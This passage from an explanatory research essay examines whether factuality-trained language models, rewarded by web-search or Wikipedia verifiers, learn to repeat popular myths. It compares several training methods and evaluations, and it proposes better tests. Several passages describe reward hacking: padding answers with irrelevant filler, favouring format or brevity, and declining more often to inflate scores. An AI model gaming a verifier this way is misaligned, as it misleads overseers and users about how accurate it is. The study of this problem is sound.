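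A myth that the policy states half the time therefore spreads about 46 times as fast as one it states 2% of the time. If all eight rollouts in a group give the true answer, they get the same reward and the policy learns nothing from them. Early stopping therefore protects best against myths that the original model rarely states, and less well against those it already states about half the time. Many misconceptions learned from web text may be of the second kind.

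Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped training if a checkpoint (a saved version of the policy) lost more than 10% on any of their tests of general usefulness. These tests cover instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and coding, and none is designed to detect popular misconceptions. The rule can limit the spread of a myth by ending training sooner, but repeating a myth wouldn't by itself trigger the rule.

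### The pages behind Binary RAR's reward

Whether the contradiction-only reward favours a myth depends on which pages the developer saved. Chen, Asai and colleagues took their prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and OpenAI's models, and used GPT-4.1 to select those whose responses contained checkable facts. For each prompt, they searched Google with what they call the "ground-truth response" and saved up to ten pages, dropping prompts whose searches returned fewer than three.

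The paper doesn't define "ground-truth response". WildChat has no verified answers, and OpenAI's models wrote the only responses that the paper describes at this stage, so the search query was probably a model-written response.

If so, an error in that response could have selected the evidence that later supported it:

1. A person asks an OpenAI model a question, and its response includes a misconception.
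2. The developer searches for the response and saves pages that match its wording, some of which repeat the misconception.
3. During training, a rollout that repeats the misconception agrees with those pages and gets a reward of 1.
4. A rollout that states the truth contradicts them and gets 0.

The "engineered famine" query had the same problem, because the false story's wording led the search to pages that repeated the story. The policy could pick up an older model's errors this way without training on that model's answers.

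The effect may be limited. A long response contains many statements, most of them probably true, so one error may barely change the reward. A search for a well-known myth also often finds corrections. And if the model invented a detail that no page repeats, the search would find either nothing or pages that contradict it. The risk is greatest for short responses built around a misconception that many pages repeat.

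Chen, Asai and colleagues describe the saved pages as reliable, but don't mention rating the sources or checking the publishers in any other way. The judging model, Qwen3 32B, is unlikely to catch false claims in those pages. False evidence often overturned its correct verdicts in Sun and colleagues' experiment, and the Binary RAR prompt includes an instruction to trust the search results.

A developer could test for this problem by checking each response with two searches, one using the response itself and one using a neutral question, then comparing how often each set of pages contradicts the responses.

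### Weighting a verdict by its dependence on the evidence

A developer could also make doubtful verdicts count for less. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *FARCA*, do this by measuring how much each verdict depends on a key piece of evidence. Their method checks the facts in a model's reasoning in five steps:

1. GPT-4o splits the reasoning into single facts and records which words express each one.
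2. A small verifier gives each fact a score *h* from 0 to 1 for how well the evidence supports it, which becomes *r* = 2*h* − 1, so that −1 means contradicted and +1 means supported.
3. The system removes the evidence sentence most similar to the fact, and the verifier scores the fact again.
4. The change in *r*, called Δ, determines a reliability weight *w*.
5. The weight controls how strongly the verdict affects the reward and the words that express the fact.

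The formula for the weight is

*w* = 1 ÷ (1 + exp[−(Δ − 0.16) ÷ 0.2])

The median Δ in a sample of the training data is 0.16, so a fact with that Δ gets a weight of 0.5. The weight depends on Δ because a verdict that stays the same when its best evidence is removed may come from the verifier's own tendencies rather than the text. In a pilot study, Xie, Zheng and colleagues compared three verifiers' verdicts with human labels, and all three verifiers were more accurate on facts with a larger Δ.

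The weight also helped in training. A small Qwen model trained with the full method averaged 25.4 across four factuality tests, compared with 24.4 when every verdict was given full weight. On TruthfulQA, the test built around misconceptions, the scores were 45.4% and 43.9%. These differences are small and come from one model, and the paper reports no repeated runs for this comparison.

The evidence in this experiment was also much cleaner than what an open web search returns. Each training question on general knowledge came with a known answer and relevant extracts from Wikipedia, so a wrong verdict is more likely to come from the verifier misreading good evidence than from an inaccurate page. The policy also earned a separate reward for giving the known answer, which could outweigh a wrong verdict on one of its facts.

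With web pages, the weight can't distinguish a myth from a truth. The table applies the formula to invented scores:

| Fact | *h* with all the evidence | *h* without the closest sentence | Δ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myth stated in one passage | 0.95 | 0.10 | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| Truth stated in one passage | 0.95 | 0.10 | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| Myth stated in several passages | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
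| Truth stated in several passages | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.35 |

A myth supported by only one bad page gets almost full weight, because the verdict depends entirely on that page. A myth that several passages repeat gets about a third of the full weight. This gives some protection against popular misconceptions, but the method reduces the weight of well-supported truths by just as much. The weight also can't fall below 0.31, which is its value when removing the sentence changes nothing.

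The weight can even reverse a useful penalty. FARCA adjusts the advantage of the words that express a fact:

adjusted advantage = (1 − *w*) × *A* + *w* × *r* × |*A*|

Here *A* is the advantage of the whole rollout. Suppose a rollout relies on a myth, reaches the wrong final answer and has an *A* of −1. If one passage supports the myth, *w* is almost 1 and *r* is 0.9, so the words that state the myth get an adjusted advantage of about +0.9 and become more likely. If several passages support it, the adjusted advantage is about −0.33, so training still discourages the myth, but only about a third as strongly as it would without the adjustment.

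## What tests of factuality-trained models show about misconceptions

The formulas show how false support could make a policy more likely to repeat a myth, but not whether this happens in practice. Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would involve training a model on verdicts from web search and counting how often it repeated popular misconceptions before and after. Researchers have tested many models trained for factuality, but often with a verifier much like the one that supplied the reward, so these tests can't detect a misconception that both verifiers accept.

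### When the test reads the same pages as the reward

An evaluation is circular if the test relies on the same evidence or judgments as the training. If the pages used to set the reward repeat a myth and the test verifier finds the same pages, a model that learned the myth in training will score higher on the test.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with one claim each, and 100 of the questions concern myths that nearly every page repeats. The verifier is always right about the claims on the other 900 questions, but it accepts every myth and rejects every true statement that contradicts one.

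| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to ordinary questions, out of 900 | 180 | 90 |
| Answers that repeat a myth, out of 100 | 40 | 80 |
| Answers that correctly reject a myth, out of 100 | 60 | 20 |
| Errors according to the verifier | 180 + 60 = 240 (24%) | 90 + 20 = 110 (11%) |
| Real errors | 180 + 40 = 220 (22%) | 90 + 80 = 170 (17%) |

The measured error rate falls by more than half, even though the model repeats twice as many myths after training. The real error rate also falls, but only because the model improves on the ordinary questions. If training had changed only the answers about myths, the measured rate would have fallen from 24% to 20% while the real rate rose from 22% to 26%.

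Using a different judging model or human checkers wouldn't solve this problem if they saw only the same pages. For *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, two researchers labelled 300 claims that VeriScore had judged. Where the two agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of the claims VeriScore had accepted. But under the labelling rules, they could use only the evidence they were given, not their own knowledge or a new search. The result is good evidence that VeriScore reads supporting pages correctly, but it doesn't show that the pages are right.

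Researchers often test a model with the same fact-checker they used to train it. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used VeriScore for both. Two other methods, FLAME and FactAlign, used FActScore and SAFE in much the same way.

### Five methods on one model

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026) compares five methods by retraining the same model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with each. FLAME, FactAlign and FactGRPO (the paper's name for Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' method) favour claims that retrieved evidence supports. The other two, KnowRL and FAITH, mainly score short answers against a known correct answer.

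The researchers used VeriScore to check long answers to 495 requests for biographies and 253 other factual prompts. They also asked 1,000 short factual questions from the SimpleQA test and all 817 TruthfulQA questions. No method significantly beat the untrained model, apart from one small gain and one that came from very short answers. In the reproduction, the supported share of claims in biographies rose from 35.8% to 36.9%, whereas Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had reported a rise from 25.9% to 47.1%.

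TruthfulQA is the only one of these tests built around misconceptions. The table gives the results as judged by GPT-4o, with the share of wrong answers calculated from the other two columns.

| Model | Correct | Declined to answer | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.6% | 10.8% | 47.6% |
| FLAME | 42.4% | 10.8% | 46.8% |
| FactAlign | 43.5% | 11.1% | 45.4% |
| KnowRL | 40.3% | 12.4% | 47.3% |
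| FactGRPO | 23.1% | 36.8% | 40.1% |
| FAITH | 17.0% | 2.9% | 80.1% |

FactGRPO's reward uses web verdicts, and its share of correct answers fell by 18.5 points after training. That drop alone does not show the predicted failure, because the share of wrong answers also fell, by 7.5 points, as the model declined to answer far more often. When it did answer, it was right less often than the untrained model (36.6% against 46.6%).

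FAITH gave many more wrong answers, but its reward doesn't use web evidence. FAITH also learned to write extremely short replies, averaging three words for a biography, and a reply that short can be wrong without repeating the myth.

The timing of the drops also suggests that the rewards didn't cause them. Before reinforcement learning, both models went through supervised training to imitate example answers, and by the end of it FactGRPO had already fallen to 23.6% and FAITH to 16.5%. Reinforcement learning then corrected 38 of FactGRPO's wrong answers and made 42 of its correct answers wrong. The researchers link the two large drops to changes in the format of the answers.

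This is still only weak evidence that the rewards are harmless. The FactGRPO run lasted 400 steps, about a tenth of the original training, and adjusted only a small set of added parameters. In an almost identical earlier run, the average reward rose only from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80. When training changes a model's behavior so little, the model has little chance to learn the reward's mistakes. The researchers also trained each method only once. Regrading the answers with another judging model changed up to a third of the TruthfulQA labels, although both large drops remained.

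### How far the rewards disagree

If all five rewards measured factuality, they should rank the same answers in roughly the same order. To test this, the researchers used each reward to score answers from the untrained model and four of the trained models. They left out FAITH's answers because these were too short to compare.

The FLAME reward scored the FLAME model below the untrained one. The KnowRL and FAITH rewards scored it above the untrained one, although no benchmark showed a significant gain. FactGRPO's reward scored its own model far above the others, but only because every other model's answers failed the reward's format check and received the minimum score of −1. FactAlign's reward ranked the FactGRPO model last. The researchers conclude that the rewards favour length, format or brevity more than factuality.

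A policy can earn such a reward with irrelevant facts, as in the answer about Leon Wildes. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a model trained on an early version of the FactGRPO reward wrote that it had no information about him. It then described what garden designers do in general, and scored 0.93 out of 1 for factuality. Such filler can also hide a misconception. If an answer contains one myth among ten claims, adding ten safe but irrelevant claims halves the myth's share without correcting it.

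The apparent effect of training also depended on the evidence used to check the biographies. The FLAME and FactGRPO models scored slightly below the untrained model when the researchers used web search, but above it when they checked the same biographies against Wikipedia. Agreement with either source doesn't guarantee that a claim is true.

### A reward from Wikipedia and the model's memory

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, describe a method called KLCF, which does all its fact-checking before reinforcement learning begins:

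1. The base model (the model before this training) answers each training question eight times.
2. A second model extracts the claims from the answers.
3. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compares each claim with ten documents from a July 2025 copy of Wikipedia. It labels the claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information.
4. The developers filter the supported claims into a checklist of facts for each question.
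5. They train a copy of the base model on the supported and refuted claims, so that it learns to rate whether a claim is true without looking anything up.

In the best-performing version, the factual part of the reward is

reward = ¼ × recall + ¼ × precision + ½ × truthfulness

Recall is the share of the checklist that the answer states correctly. Precision is the share of the checklist facts addressed in the answer that are correct. Truthfulness is the average rating of all the claims in the answer. Smaller terms cover writing quality, format and length.

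Calculating these rewards took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 seconds for a reward based on FActScore. KLCF also avoids several problems of the open web, since content farms and planted pages can't enter the evidence directly and the query can't lead to a site that invented the story. If Wikipedia debunks a myth, the judging model should label it as refuted, and the policy should then lose reward for repeating it.

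Errors in Wikipedia can still enter both the checklist and the ratings. During the decade when Wikipedia falsely named Alan MacMasters as the inventor of the toaster, this method could have put that claim on a checklist. The checklist also contains only claims that the base model made. If all eight answers repeat a myth, the correction can't appear on the checklist, even if Wikipedia states it clearly.

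Myths that Wikipedia doesn't address are another gap. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the three sets of training questions produced about 693,000 labelled claims, of which 80% were supported, 4% were refuted and 17% lacked enough information. The rating model never trains on the last group, so its ratings of similar claims depend on what the base model had already learned. It correctly rated 83% of the claims in a test set split equally between true and false, but that set wasn't designed to test misconceptions.

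Li and colleagues acknowledge that the base model's knowledge may be wrong and that their approach "could reinforce these mistakes". They argue that the Wikipedia labels reduce this risk, which is plausible for myths that Wikipedia corrects.

Their main results don't test that argument independently. The 14-billion-parameter model's FActScore rose from 46.8% to 61.2%, but this test used the same copy of Wikipedia and the same judging model that had labelled the training claims. A false claim labelled as true in training could therefore also count as correct in the test.

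In a separate comparison on one set of factual questions, GPT-4.1 ranked the trained model's answers above those of the base model 94.6% of the time. But its task was to judge which answers people would prefer, and people may well prefer a fluent answer that agrees with a popular myth.

### Hallucination tests in system cards

AI companies also use models with web access to grade their finished products. They publish some of the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes the full instructions for one such test. In this test, the company's o3 model lists the claims in an answer, then checks them in groups of ten, with up to three web searches per claim, and marks each one true, false or unsure.

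The grader has to provide links and excerpts as evidence. But its instructions don't specify which sources to trust, or require it to check whether several pages copied one another. It could therefore follow its instructions exactly and still mark a widely repeated myth as true.

For another test, on prompts typical of ChatGPT use, OpenAI had people independently assess claims that its web-connected grader had extracted. They agreed with the grader 75% of the time. When OpenAI examined the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to correctly identify more errors than the people did.

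This is reassuring about ordinary errors, but less so about misconceptions. The human checkers may believe the same myth as the grader, or find the same pages when they look it up. OpenAI doesn't say what sources they used. If both the checker and the grader accept a myth, the case counts toward the 75% agreement, and examining the disagreements won't reveal it.

By this measure, GPT-5's thinking model had a hallucination rate 65% lower than o3's. Much of that probably reflects real progress, since most claims in ordinary conversations aren't popular myths. But as in the invented count, the measured rate can fall sharply while errors on a small group of misconceptions increase. In describing the test, OpenAI doesn't say whether the same grader also supplied training rewards. If it didn't, the evaluation isn't strictly circular, but it can still miss false claims that web sources support.

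OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a different test, based on conversations in which ChatGPT users had flagged a factual error. OpenAI measured whether Astra made any error and whether it repeated the flagged one. Astra did better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures.

The hallucination section doesn't explain how OpenAI graded the answers or whether people checked the grades. Fortune (2026) quotes Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who complained that the card gives "barely any details" about its internal hallucination benchmark, not even the number of test items.

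Users who know a subject first-hand may flag errors that a web search would wrongly confirm. But people rarely flag a myth they believe, and some may even flag the correct answer. Unless somebody checks the flags, a measure based on them could penalise a model for repeating a true statement.

### What a valid test needs

A valid test needs false claims whose labels don't depend on what appears on most web pages. Researchers could base the labels on primary sources, which the professional fact-checkers Warren and colleagues interviewed also try to use. For the claim about knuckle cracking, they would read the medical studies.

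The researchers would also need to know how the web treats each claim. They could search for it with both a neutral question and the claim's own wording, then have people count the pages that repeat it and those that debunk it. This would give four groups, with different expected results:

| | Seldom debunked | Often debunked |
|---|---|---|
| **Often repeated** | The verifier often rewards the myth, so training is most likely to spread it. | Pages conflict, so training may favour declining to answer. |
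| **Seldom repeated** | Verdicts depend on a few pages, or are inconclusive. | The verifier usually rejects the claim, so training should make it rarer. |

If the model repeated more falsehoods only in the first group, bad evidence would be a likely cause. If it repeated more in all four, a change in format or a general loss of knowledge would be more likely. TruthfulQA doesn't sort its questions this way. Many of them concern famous, often-debunked myths, so the overall score could stay stable even if the model repeated more falsehoods in the riskiest group.

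The model should answer without web access, both before and after training, so that the test measures what it has learned. Graders should compare its answers with the fixed labels instead of searching again. They should also record whether the model states the truth, repeats the myth, makes another error or declines to answer.

A single score can be misleading. When *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* retested KnowRL's published model on 500 SimpleQA questions, the model's score rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, but its number of correct answers fell from nine to two. The score excluded questions the model declined, and the model now declined 93% of the 500.

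To isolate the effect of bad pages, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same prompts with the same reward formula. One copy would receive verdicts based on ordinary search results, and the other verdicts based on pages that people had checked for accuracy. They would test both copies after any supervised stage and again after reinforcement learning, and confirm that the reward had risen. Keeping some myths out of the training prompts would help show whether the model had learned particular falsehoods or a general tendency to give the popular answer.

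The test would also have to be large. If a model repeats 40% of 200 myths, the margin of error is about seven points either way, so a rise of three points could easily go unnoticed. Comparing answers to the same questions before and after training would help, as would repeating each training run several times.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) similarly separates rewards from correctness, but in a much simpler task, in which a model has to replace every digit of a number according to a fixed rule. The full check covers every replacement in the final answer, but the reward depends only on the last one. The researchers can therefore see whether a higher reward comes from better answers or from exploiting the incomplete check. They also repeat the reinforcement learning with five random seeds. However, their verifier never rejects a correct answer, whereas a search-backed verifier can.
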